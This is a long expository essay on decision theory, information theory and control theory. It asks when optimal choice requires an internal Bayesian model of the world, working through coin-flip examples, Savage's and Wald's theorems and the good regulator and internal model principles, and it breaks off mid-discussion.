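# When acting optimally requires an internal Bayesian model of the world, and when a shortcut suffices

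## The question and the ideas it needs

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of how an ideal agent chooses when it is unsure of the facts. The ideal agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the best average result. "Agent" here means anything that takes in observations and selects actions, from a person to a household device. Some agents choose exactly as the ideal prescribes, but people disagree about whether they must therefore contain something like the ideal agent's picture of the world. Two familiar cases suggest opposite answers.

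A thermostat switches the heater on when the room is colder than the setting on its dial, and off when the room is warmer. This rule keeps the room comfortable through cloudy mornings and open doors, though nothing in the device represents a cloud or a door. The designer had to know that heaters warm rooms and that this heater was strong enough for this room. But that knowledge stayed with the designer, as Richard Kennaway argues in the discussion of his essay *Without Models*, and the device works only by following its rule.

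Now suppose a doctor takes a new patient's medical history. That evening, after the patient has gone home, a pharmacist calls to ask whether penicillin is safe, and then a surgeon asks about the risk of bleeding. The doctor couldn't have known which questions would come, so no single comparison would have been enough. She needed to keep information about the patient that she could use to work out answers to questions nobody had asked yet.

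Does choosing well show that an agent has an internal model? For now, an internal model can mean a state inside the agent that carries information about the world and can serve many tasks. The two cases differ in how much the agent must remember of what it has seen, given what people may later ask of it. Defining that difference exactly requires some terms from decision theory, probability and information theory.

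### Decisions and probabilities

A decision problem consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a utility for each action in each state, which is a number for how good the result would be. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. Life aboard has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has utility 100 either way.

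The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s), summed over the states s.

If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living aboard has expected utility 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so Thoma's chooser should sail. The break-even probability is about 44%. Someone who is 50% sure the boat is seaworthy and someone who is 95% sure will both go to sea, so this decision requires no opinion more precise than "above 44%".

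A task is a particular decision problem that an agent may face. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the task and what the agent has observed. For example, "turn the heater on if the room is below the set temperature" is a policy.

Probabilities change with evidence. The prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, and the posterior is what it has after taking the evidence into account by Bayes' rule:

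P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) · P(state) / P(observation).

Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one with heads on both sides. You take one without looking, so the prior is ½ for each, then flip it and see heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the update as zeroing and rescaling. Before the flip there were three possibilities: fair coin and heads (¼), fair coin and tails (¼), and two-headed coin and heads (½). Seeing heads reduces the probability of fair coin and tails to zero. The other two keep their ratio of 1 to 2 and are rescaled to sum to one, which gives ⅓ for the fair coin and ⅔ for the two-headed one. The entry says that probabilities ought to change *as if* one had gone through these steps, since other procedures can have the same effect. The standard rule therefore leaves open how the update is computed.

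### One hundred flips and a bet

The example from here on is an agent that watches 100 flips of a coin without knowing its bias θ, the chance of heads on any flip. The agent's prior is uniform, meaning that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the first flip. Some time after the last flip, someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the next flip comes up heads, at a price of c dollars.

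This is a decision problem in which the states are the possible biases and the actions are to buy or to decline. If utility is measured in dollars, buying is worth θ − c on average when the bias is θ, and declining is worth nothing. The agent does not know θ, so it should replace θ with its own probability of heads and buy whenever that probability is higher than the price c.

What is that probability after k heads in 100 flips? If the bias is θ, any particular record with k heads and 100 − k tails has probability

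θ^k · (1 − θ)^(100−k).

Under a uniform prior the posterior is proportional to the same expression. The chance that the next flip is heads is the posterior mean, the average of θ under the posterior:

∫ θ^(k+1) (1 − θ)^(100−k) dθ  /  ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(100−k) dθ.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1 and have known values: (k+1)! (100−k)! / 102! for the upper one and k! (100−k)! / 101! for the lower. Nearly everything cancels, and the result is

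(k + 1) / 102.

This is Laplace's rule of succession for 100 trials. After 60 heads, the agent should put the chance of another head at 61/102, or about 0.598, so it should buy at 55 cents and refuse at 62. After 100 heads out of 100, the chance is 101/102. The agent is then nearly sure of heads, but a coin with a tails side could still have produced such a run.

The formula uses only k from the record. Ignoring the order of the flips involves no approximation, because two records with the same number of heads have the same probability under every possible bias. For example, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability θ(1 − θ), whatever θ is. An agent that already knows there was one head learns nothing more about the bias from hearing when it came.

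Statisticians call such a quantity a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps all the information in the data about a particular unknown. Here k is sufficient for θ, provided that the bias stays the same throughout and one flip does not influence the next. If the coin wore down as it was flipped, late flips would be better evidence of its current bias than early ones, and the count alone would not be enough. The count is also sufficient only for the bias, so an agent that expects to be asked whether the seventeenth flip was heads needs to keep more than k.

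### Measuring information

We need a unit to compare how much information is stored in a count and a full record, or in a thermostat's reading and a doctor's notes. The usual unit is the bit, which comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper on telegraphs and telephones that founded information theory. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit. N such devices have 2^N joint positions and store N bits.

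Entropy measures uncertainty in the same unit. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. A flip that comes up heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, because its result is easy to predict. An outcome that is certain has zero entropy.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X given A). Shannon illustrated it with a noisy line. A source sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in every hundred. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, rather than the 990 you would get by counting correct digits, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. That uncertainty amounts to 0.081 bits per digit. If noise flipped half of the digits at random, half would still arrive correct, but the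 receiver could do as well by tossing coins, so no information would get through.

The same measure applies to an agent's actions. If a room is too cold half the time and the heater is on at exactly those times, the heater's state carries one bit of information about whether the room is too cold. If the heater ran at random, its state would carry none.

A channel is anything that takes an input and produces an output, perhaps with errors. Its capacity is the greatest mutual information between input and output that any source can achieve. For Shannon's noisy line, the best source sends zeros and ones equally often, so the 919 bits a second is its capacity. A noiseless channel with K distinguishable outputs can carry at most log₂ K bits per use.

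### Memory as a channel

Under these definitions, the two ends of a channel can be in the same place at different times, so memory is a channel from what an agent observed to what it later does. *Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a description of memory as communication between an agent's earlier and later selves. It measures retained history in bits per decision, on the same scale as messages from other agents.

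Talebirad and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether history can stand in for messages. Pairs of language-model agents played a game in which one had to tell the other which of four shapes was the target, using up to three symbols. Without deliberate repetition of targets, the pairs needed 2.67 symbols on average to do this reliably. When the previous target came back 95% of the time, one symbol was enough. Messages did not get shorter when the targets followed a hidden fixed cycle, although past targets in principle determined the next one. The evidence is thin, with three runs per condition in each batch, and the shorter messages cannot be credited to memory because the experiment never took the history away from the agents. The cycle result is still a useful warning that an agent's record can contain information the agent is unable to use.

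*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) makes the channel picture precise. In the most general case, a policy maps the whole history of observations to an action. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length (100 coin flips allow more than 10³⁰ records), so a table with an entry for each is infeasible. Fox instead gives the agent a memory state and two rules. One updates the memory from its old value and the new observation, and the other selects an action from the memory. For the coin, the update rule is "add one if heads", and the action rule compares (k + 1)/102 with the price. Fox then treats the links between sensors, memory and action as channels with limited information rates.

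An agent with no memory, which Fox calls reactive, must act on its present observation alone. The simple thermostat is reactive, and it does well because the present temperature is enough to act on. But Fox notes that, in general, the best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. The loss is milder in the coin example. If the ticket's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and a dollar, an agent that remembers nothing from the flips can do no better than to buy below 50 cents, which gains it 12.5 cents per offer on average. An agent that has kept the count gains 16.6 cents, and one that knew the exact bias would gain 16.7.

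How much information must pass through the channel depends heavily on when the agent learns its task. In *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper on memory for language-model agents, the agent compresses its history into one of K memory states while it can see the current query. One bit would then be enough for the coin, because the agent could compare the price with the record of flips and pass on only "buy" or "decline". In John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the agent must decide what to keep from its data before a second batch of data determines which decision problem it faces. The doctor is in this position, and so is the agent with the coin if it learns the price only after it can no longer see the flips.

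Storing only "buy" or "decline" is then no use, because the right choice depends on a price the agent doesn't yet know. Bets at every price form a rich set of tasks, meaning that any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one task. For instance, the agent should refuse an offer at 60 cents after 60 heads but accept it after 61. An agent with unlimited storage could keep the whole record and calculate nothing until the offer came, so Wentworth assumes that the agent stores as little as it can while still choosing optimally. For the coin, that means storing a count that fits in seven bits instead of a hundred-bit record.

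The proposed answer, still to be tested, is that an agent can choose well on one task, or on a few it can prepare for, without a model, because a shortcut may yield the same actions. Under the same proposal, the agent needs a model if it must choose optimally on a rich set of tasks that arrive only after the observations are gone, while retaining as little as possible. What it retains must then be equivalent to the posterior.

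## Choosing as if one were Bayesian, and why the difference matters

To test this proposal we have to keep an agent's choices apart from whatever produces them. An agent is as-if Bayesian on a set of tasks if a Bayesian could have made all of its choices. More exactly, there must be some prior over the states such that, for every record of observations x the agent might see and every task t in the set, the agent's policy π picks an action with the highest expected utility under the posterior:

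π(x, t) maximises Σ p(s | x) · u_t(a, s) over the actions a.

This condition constrains how the agent's outputs depend on its inputs, but not how the agent computes them. It still rules out some behaviour if the utilities are fixed in advance. For example, suppose an agent wants only dollars and has seen a particular record of flips. If it would buy the ticket at 60 cents but refuse it at 50, no prior makes both choices optimal.

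If the ticket always costs 55 cents, a Bayesian with the uniform prior buys when (k + 1)/102 is above 0.55, which means after 56 or more heads. A mechanical counter could do the same if someone set it to 56, made it count down by one at each head, and wired it to buy on reaching zero. The two have the same policy, although only the Bayesian computes a posterior.

The policy doesn't even determine which Bayesian the counter resembles. A second Bayesian might start out thinking the coin is probably close to fair, as a person with the uniform prior would after seeing four heads and four tails. She would put the chance of another head at (k + 5)/110 and would also buy from 56 heads upward. After 80 heads the two Bayesians would give different probabilities, 79.4% and 77.3%, but nobody could tell them apart by watching them buy at 55 cents.

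### Friedman's billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman made "as if" famous in a 1953 essay on method. He suggested that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knows the equations for the balls' paths, judges every angle by eye and does the calculations instantly. Nobody believes that players do this, but Friedman trusted the hypothesis because a player who couldn't reach much the same results by some route would not be an expert. He used the same argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise expected returns, although managers don't solve systems of equations.

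Friedman was defending a way of making predictions, and he held that a hypothesis must include an account of where it works. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, for example, works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. Likewise, the billiard hypothesis works on the tables where the player learned, but it may not work on a slightly tilted table, where someone who really solved the equations would only have to add a term.

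Another of Friedman's examples gives a reason to care about mechanism. The leaves on a tree are arranged much as if each had worked out how to catch the most sunlight. Friedman still preferred the explanation that leaves grow where the sun falls, because it belongs to a more general theory and covers more cases.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage, the statistician with whom Friedman had first used the billiard example, gave the idea a mathematical form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with preferences between acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states. His axioms demand a good deal of those preferences:

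- The agent ranks all acts, including ones nobody will ever offer, and the ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- Which of two consequences the agent prefers does not depend on the state in which they arrive.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
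- The agent is not indifferent between all consequences.
- The agent can divide the states into events so small that changing an act's consequence on any one of them never reverses a strict preference. This requires infinitely many states.

A further axiom handles acts with infinitely many different consequences. From these assumptions Savage derived probabilities p and utilities u that reproduce the whole ranking. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper in philosophy, gives a version for finitely many states, which amounts to this:

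the agent ranks f at least as high as g exactly when Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) · u(g(s)).

The probabilities come from comparing bets. Suppose a wheel has 100 equal sectors, and an agent can win the same prize by betting on the wheel or on rain tomorrow. It prefers betting on rain to betting that the wheel will stop on one of 30 named sectors, but with 31 named sectors it prefers the wheel. Its probability of rain then lies between 0.30 and 0.31, and a wheel with more sectors would narrow that range. Savage's small-events axiom guarantees that the possible states of the world can be divided as finely as the derivation needs.

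"As if" means that the agent ranks actions in the same order as their expected utilities under p and u. The theorem does not show whether the agent calculated those utilities. It also requires more information than behaviour usually provides. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a policy specifies only the most preferred action, whereas Savage requires a ranking of all actions.

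### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald arrived at Bayesian rules without any axioms about preferences between bets. He wanted to know which rules for turning data into actions could be improved on. A rule has an average loss in each state of the world. One rule dominates another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

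Take the drawer with the two coins again. This time, after seeing one flip, you guess which coin you drew and lose $1 if you are wrong. There are four rules that involve no randomness:

| Rule | Average loss if fair | Average loss if two-headed |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "fair" | 0 | $1 |
| Always guess "two-headed" | $1 | 0 |
| "Two-headed" after heads, "fair" after tails | $0.50 | 0 |
| "Fair" after heads, "two-headed" after tails | $0.50 | $1 |

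Following the flip sensibly dominates always guessing "two-headed", and always guessing "fair" dominates following the flip backwards. The remaining rules are always guessing "fair", following the flip sensibly, and random mixtures of the two. Plotted by their losses, these rules form a straight line from (0, 1) to (½, 0), and every other rule lies above it.

The slope of that line corresponds to a prior of ⅔ that the coin is fair. Under that prior, always guessing "fair" costs ⅓ of a dollar on average, and following the flip costs ⅔ · ½, which is also ⅓. Every mixture of the two costs the same, so all of them are Bayes rules for that prior. Always guessing "fair" costs less than following the flip if the prior is higher than ⅔, and more if it is lower.

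Wald proved the general result that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior if there are finitely many states, the agent may randomise, and the set of achievable losses includes its lower boundary. Mixing rules makes this set convex, so a flat surface can touch it at any undominated point, and the tilt of the surface gives the prior. With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes rules. The standard example is estimating the centre of a bell curve by the sample average, with squared error as the loss. No prior produces this rule exactly, but the Bayes rules for wider and wider priors approach it.

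An observer can therefore find a prior that makes any undominated rule optimal, but the prior need not be unique, and the rule's user need not know of it. Following the flip is optimal for every prior that gives the fair coin a chance of ⅔ or less. Wald also took the chance of each observation in each state as given, so the statistician who analyses the rule has a model of the coins even if the person guessing has none. Some Bayes rules are also dominated. Always guessing "two-headed" is optimal for someone certain that the coin has two heads, but following the flip does equally well if the coin has two heads and better if it is fair.

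### From choices to beliefs

The theorems do not show that an agent with coherent choices has the probabilities that fit them. Richens and colleagues observe that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random, which an agent can do without learning anything about the world. The simplest way is to give every outcome the same utility, so that every action is optimal. This relies on choosing the utilities after seeing the behaviour. If we know that an agent wants dollars, and it buys tickets at random whatever their price, it will soon accept a high price and refuse a low one on the same evidence, which no prior can justify.

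Fixing the utilities removes the most trivial cases, but the counter would still pass at 55 cents. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, a draft of a paper they published in 2011, the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg compare the inference to treating a bank machine as a tireless human teller because one can represent it that way. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes exchanging his degrees of belief and utilities for Moriarty's while keeping his old preferences. The theorem would assign Holmes the same probabilities as before, though they would no longer match his degrees of belief.

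In a study by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, pea plants grew their roots in ways that depended on both the average and the variance of the nutrients in each pot. The philosopher Ned Block took this as a warning that human perception, like the plants, might follow some Bayesian norms without representing probabilities. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), Rescorla defends the view that some mental processes really are Bayesian, but he agrees that the plants have no degrees of belief. He notes that a machine could also be built to respond to how often a biased coin lands heads without needing degrees of belief.

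### Real degrees of belief, or a summary of choices

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes a mentalistic interpretation, which treats probabilities and utilities as real psychological states that help cause choices, from a behaviouristic one, which treats them as a compact way of describing the choices. He reports that philosophers typically take the first and economists the second.

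The same preferences fit many sets of numbers, which is a problem for realists. An example Lyle Zynda published in 2000, which *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends, replaces each probability p with c = 9p + 1. Degrees of belief then run from 1 to 10, so they are not probabilities. Instead of averaging utilities, the example adds up c · u − u. In the boat example, where the chance of a seaworthy boat was 50%, each state now gets a c of 5.5. Going to sea scores 4.5 · 200 + 4.5 · 20 = 990 and staying at home scores 900. These are nine times the old values of 110 and 100, so the ranking is unchanged, as it is in every other decision.

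A realist can answer that this is only a change of scale, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The draft defends such a view, on which representations with the same structure describe the same beliefs. Another of its examples is harder to answer this way, because utilities in it depend on the state. Suppose someone is only 20% sure that the boat is seaworthy, but everything matters four times as much to them if it is. With utilities of 500 at sea and 250 at home in the good state, and 12.5 and 62.5 in the bad one, going to sea is worth 0.2 · 500 + 0.8 · 12.5 = 110 and staying at home is worth 100. This pessimist chooses exactly like the person who thought the chances were even. Savage's axioms allow this, because the order of the consequences is the same in both states. The probabilities in his theorem are unique only if we also require each consequence to have the same utility in every state.

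This is harmless for those who treat the numbers as a summary of choices, since on their view the numbers don't describe any further fact. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, describes two benefits of this view. By ignoring what causes an agent's choices, decision theory can apply to animals whose minds may differ greatly from ours, and it may unify behaviour that comes from quite different processes. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want everyday psychological explanations should read the preferences in the models behaviourally. Okasha holds that the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that advice about how to choose requires the behaviouristic one.

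Meacham and Weisberg reject the theorems as a foundation for either purpose. Beliefs are connected to emotion, memory and perception as well as to choice. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. People also break the rules that the theorems require. They will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the fitted probabilities don't describe what a person believes, a proof about coherent preferences can't show that the person's beliefs ought to be probabilities. A behaviourist can accept this and still hold that the preferences ought to be coherent.

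The case for real degrees of belief is strongest when it rests on explanation rather than on the theorems. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) put mental states on a par with electrons, which physicists accept without seeing. Rescorla develops the argument with an experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer, in which people in virtual reality tracked the distances they had travelled. Their estimates moved towards the average distance in the session, although feedback stopped after a few training trials. This is what one would expect if people carry a prior and update it. A fixed table of responses would not have shifted, and there was no reward to teach a new one. Block replies that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla grants the possibility but asks for a worked-out rival theory.

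Such a rival could simply keep a running average of past distances and blend it with each new measurement, with no other sign of a probability distribution. A realist would probably call that average the prior in compressed form. To separate the two views, an experiment would have to check whether the system also changes the weight it gives the average when the distances become more varied or the measurements less reliable, as Bayes' rule requires.

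We can make a literal claim about behaviour without specifying the mechanism behind it. In *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, Williams and Drayson argue that a "black-box" model, which covers only inputs and outputs, can be a true explanation rather than just a useful fiction. In that sense, it is true that the counter's policy is optimal for a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

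### The machinery inside

Even an agent that uses probabilities need not follow the textbook procedure of listing every state of the world, updating the probability of each and averaging over them. In a 2024 essay, *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth accepts that procedure as a description of the agent's behaviour but offers a different picture of how the agent works internally.

Wentworth's agent stores a network of causes instead of a list of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts have over a billion joint states, but if each fact depends directly on at most two others, 120 probabilities are enough to determine the probability of every state. The agent can also reuse pieces of the network, as a program reuses subroutines, so it can represent a world larger than its memory if that world has enough repeating structure. Most pieces need no revision when an observation arrives. For example,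 Wentworth doesn't need to revise his estimate of the price of gasoline when a bird flies past the window. He admits that nobody knows exactly which algorithm would update large models this way.

Choosing can also take little computation. An agent deciding between two dishes for lunch needs only the difference in their expected utilities. Whatever is the same under both choices cancels out, so the agent doesn't need to calculate each dish's total expected utility, which would cover everything it cares about, including the distant future.

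Two such agents may also represent the same world differently. Wentworth points out that one can model the rolls of a loaded die as depending on an unknown bias, or as correlated with each other in a complicated way, and make the same predictions. An agent watching our coin could therefore use (k + 1)/102 without representing θ internally.

Caching, by which Wentworth means storing the results of demanding calculations for later use, makes an agent depart from strictly Bayesian behaviour. For example, an agent may remember that money is useful without working out again what it would buy. If circumstances change and the stored value does not, the agent's choices can conflict with one another or with its goals. The agent can often find the fault by checking whether neighbouring values agree, but repairing it may take a lot of further thought.

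In the discussion of the essay, the writer Gwern prefers the term "amortised" inference. An agent, or the process that trains it, does a long calculation once and turns it into a fast rule that can be used many times. Gwern credits a 2002 work by Duff with comparing this to compiling a program. The compiled version is faster than the full Bayesian calculation but less flexible, because it is suited to particular cases. It may consist of only a running summary of the evidence and a threshold, like the counter set to 56. Gwern also cites a neural network trained on coin flips, from which researchers could extract a simple procedure for counting heads and tails.

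Amortising is a matter of degree. A chess program like AlphaZero has a network that compresses the results of earlier searches, but the program still searches before each move, and training then updates the network to match the improved results.

### What depends on the difference

If the seller raises the price to 62 cents, the counter still buys whenever it sees 56 or more heads. At 56 heads, it pays 62 cents for a ticket worth 55.9 cents. An agent that kept the count and the formula would wait for 63 heads. The compiled rule fails because it is too narrow. The rule "buy if k + 1 is more than 102 times the price in dollars" is just as fast and works at any price.

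Even that rule can fail if the world changes. Suppose the agent learns after the last flip that someone swapped the coin halfway through, and that 30 of the 56 heads came before the swap. Only the last 50 flips now matter, and with 26 heads among them the chance of another is 27/52, or about 52%, so the ticket isn't worth 55 cents. An agent can't work this out if it kept only the total, or only a posterior for a single fixed bias. An agent can need more knowledge to handle a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that achieves every goal as well as possible in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It would need to know that if the environment changed.

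The difference also limits what an observer can learn from someone's choices. Suppose a household pays $100 for insurance that pays out $5,000 after a flood. If a dollar is always worth the same to them, they must think the chance of a flood is at least 2%. But a dollar may well be worth more to them after a flood. If it is worth four times as much, a chance of about 0.5% would justify the same purchase. To tell which explanation is right, the observer would have to ask the household or find other evidence.

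None of the theorems implies that people should calculate with probabilities. Wald's theorem guarantees that a rule that can't be improved in one situation without doing worse in another matches some prior, but choosing a prior and deriving a rule from it may be a slow way to find such a rule. As Icard stresses, thinking takes time and energy, and being rational includes knowing when to do less of it. A billiard player who has practiced for years and seen the result of every shot immediately would gain little from writing down probabilities. Someone deciding once whether to have an operation has had no such practice and may never find out how the alternative would have gone. Explicit numbers let that person combine a surgeon's figures with their own circumstances and notice when two of their judgements conflict, though the answer will be no better than the probabilities they start with.

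## What counts as an internal model

Whether choosing well requires an internal model depends on what we call a model. So far we have used the term to mean a state inside the agent that carries information about the world and can serve many tasks. Definitions differ widely, though, and under the loosest, a golf putter held at a fixed angle is a model.

### The good regulator theorem

The most famous claim in this area comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a complex system well requires making a model of it. If so, an engineer planning traffic control for an airport would know to start with a model, and neuroscientists would have a proof that the brain must model its surroundings to the extent that it regulates well.

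In their set-up, the regulator takes an action R, the rest of the system is in a state S, and R and S together determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of Z is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as the regulator can make it.

Suppose cold days and mild days are equally common, and an unheated room is at 10°C on cold days and 20°C on mild days. A heater can add 0, 10 or 20 degrees. One regulator adds nothing on mild days. On cold days it adds 10 degrees 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. The room is then at 20°C on 95% of days and at 10°C on the other 5%, so its temperature has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the regulator added 10 degrees on every cold day, the entropy would be zero.

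Conant and Ashby's main lemma generalises this improvement. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which always lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must therefore lead to the same outcome.

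An optimal regulator could toss a coin to choose between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. If the regulator instead always takes the same action in a given state, its action is a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S). They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h".

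That last step depends on a broad sense of the word "model". The paper's abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one correspondence, but h may send many different states to the same action. The title also includes the word "every", although Conant and Ashby concede in the text that some equally successful regulators are not models, only more complicated than they need to be. They considered examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map without finding a natural boundary between models and other things, and they admitted that one might make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions.

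### What the theorem lets through

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter. Holding the putter at 63 degrees every time is then optimal and involves no randomness. Because a constant function is still a function, the putter's angle counts as a "model" of where the hole is, even though it would be the same wherever the hole was.

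At the other extreme, Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that just copies its input (the identity function) counts as a model of even a very complicated system, without working anything out. This is possible because the proof assumes the regulator receives the state S itself. The theorem therefore leaves out most of the difficulty of real control, which is working out the state from incomplete evidence.

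Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The heater in the example could add 20 degrees on cold days and 10 on mild ones, keeping the room at exactly 30°C. The entropy would be zero, as it was at 20°C, but the occupants would be too hot. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, with the designer choosing the range. This is a reasonable defence of the entropy measure, but it doesn't address the putter example.

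Some of these faults are easy to repair. In Wentworth's version, the regulator sees observations instead of the state, and maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then chooses its action based only on the posterior, because two observations that lead to the same posterior pose the same decision problem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay from 2025, proves a similar result for entropy, which is harder because the regulator can't treat each observation separately. If a room is always at 20°C on mild days and 30°C on cold ones, its temperature is predictable on either kind of day, but over a year with equal numbers of each it has an entropy of one bit.

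Neither repair constrains how the regulator works internally. The actions of the counter set to 56 heads are a function of the posterior, though the counter never computes one. Wentworth says such a regulator is *equivalent* to one that first estimates the state and then acts. The 2025 essay likewise describes all these theorems as behavioural rather than structural.

### The internal model principle

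Conant and Ashby set aside regulators that respond to their own errors, as a thermostat does. They thought this method primitive, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. If a cow relied only on the temperature centre in its brain, its body would not produce more heat until its blood had cooled, but nerves in its skin detect an icy wind before that happens.

In the mid-1970s the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Roughly, a controller can remove the error completely, and keep doing so when the equipment changes a little, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

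The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Suppose a room would be 10 degrees below its target without heating. A controller that supplies 4 degrees of heating for each degree the room is below target leaves it 2 degrees too cold, because the controller supplies the 8 degrees of heating only while that 2-degree shortfall remains. A stronger response would reduce the shortfall but not eliminate it.

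An integral controller instead keeps a running total m and supplies m degrees of heating. Every hour, once the room has settled, it adds half the current error to the total:

m(next) = m + ½e, where e = d − m

and d is the disturbance, here 10. The total starts at 0 and goes to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10, while the error falls from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and eventually to nothing. Once the error is zero the rule becomes m(next) = m. A constant disturbance obeys the same law, d(next) = d. In this sense a single accumulating number "models" the disturbance.

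The total also adapts to a faulty heater. If the heater delivers only 80% of the heat the controller commands, the total climbs to 12.5 and the error still vanishes. The total no longer equals the disturbance, but each size of disturbance still produces a different total. The controller can't keep up with a disturbance that follows a different law. If the weather outside cools by one degree every hour, the room settles at 2 degrees too cold. Removing that error requires a second accumulator to track the rate of change, and cancelling a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave requires an oscillator of the same frequency.

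Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends the principle beyond linear systems, using only sets and functions. He makes four assumptions:

- Wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in a pattern that the state of the disturbance determines.
- Regulation is eventually perfect.
- While regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
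- The sequence of controller states is enough, in principle, to tell which disturbance is at work.

The controller's states therefore follow the same law as the disturbance's, and each state of the disturbance corresponds to a different controller state. This rules out the fixed putter, as long as what it should be modelling varies.

The assumptions are demanding, though. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that a controller facing random noise has to keep reacting to stay within its margin of error, so its next state does not depend on its present state alone. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that each state of the environment determines the state of everything else. Without it, their version of the theorem still gives a model, but of the environment, the equipment and the controller together. *Some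 Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, an essay that derives the linear case, concludes that the internal model principle only shows that two notions of "containing a model" are equivalent.

The principle also covers less than its name suggests. The integral controller copies the law of the disturbance but needs no comparable copy of the room, and an ordinary thermostat has neither. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) notes that a thermostat that only switches on and off has no accumulator, so it lets the temperature swing within a band and never removes the error exactly.

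### Copies that nobody uses

Thobani's main objection is that one system can mirror another without modelling it. His first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The height of the ground under the front wheel determines the force on the spring and therefore its length, and each height gives a different length. Thobani chooses a stretch of ground that gradually levels out according to a fixed rule, and counts the bicycle as well regulated when it is level. All of Wonham's conditions then hold, so by those conditions the spring is an internal model of the ground.

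Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the spring is a model. The spring doesn't use its length to predict the ground or to work out what to do, because the length is just an effect of the ground pushing on the wheel. And nobody could lift the bicycle off the road and use the spring to find out what the next stretch will be like, because all the spring's information comes from the ground moment by moment.

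One could respond by requiring the controller to keep mirroring the disturbance after the connection between them is cut. In Thobani's second example, a rock on a beach meets this requirement. High and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. Later waves have no effect on the rock. The rock also contains a kind of clock, because it emits radiation in a steady pattern. The rock's position shows whether the first wave was high or low, and the clock shows how long ago that wave came, so together they determine the height of the present wave. We can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups, one for each wave height, and the groups will alternate exactly as the waves do.

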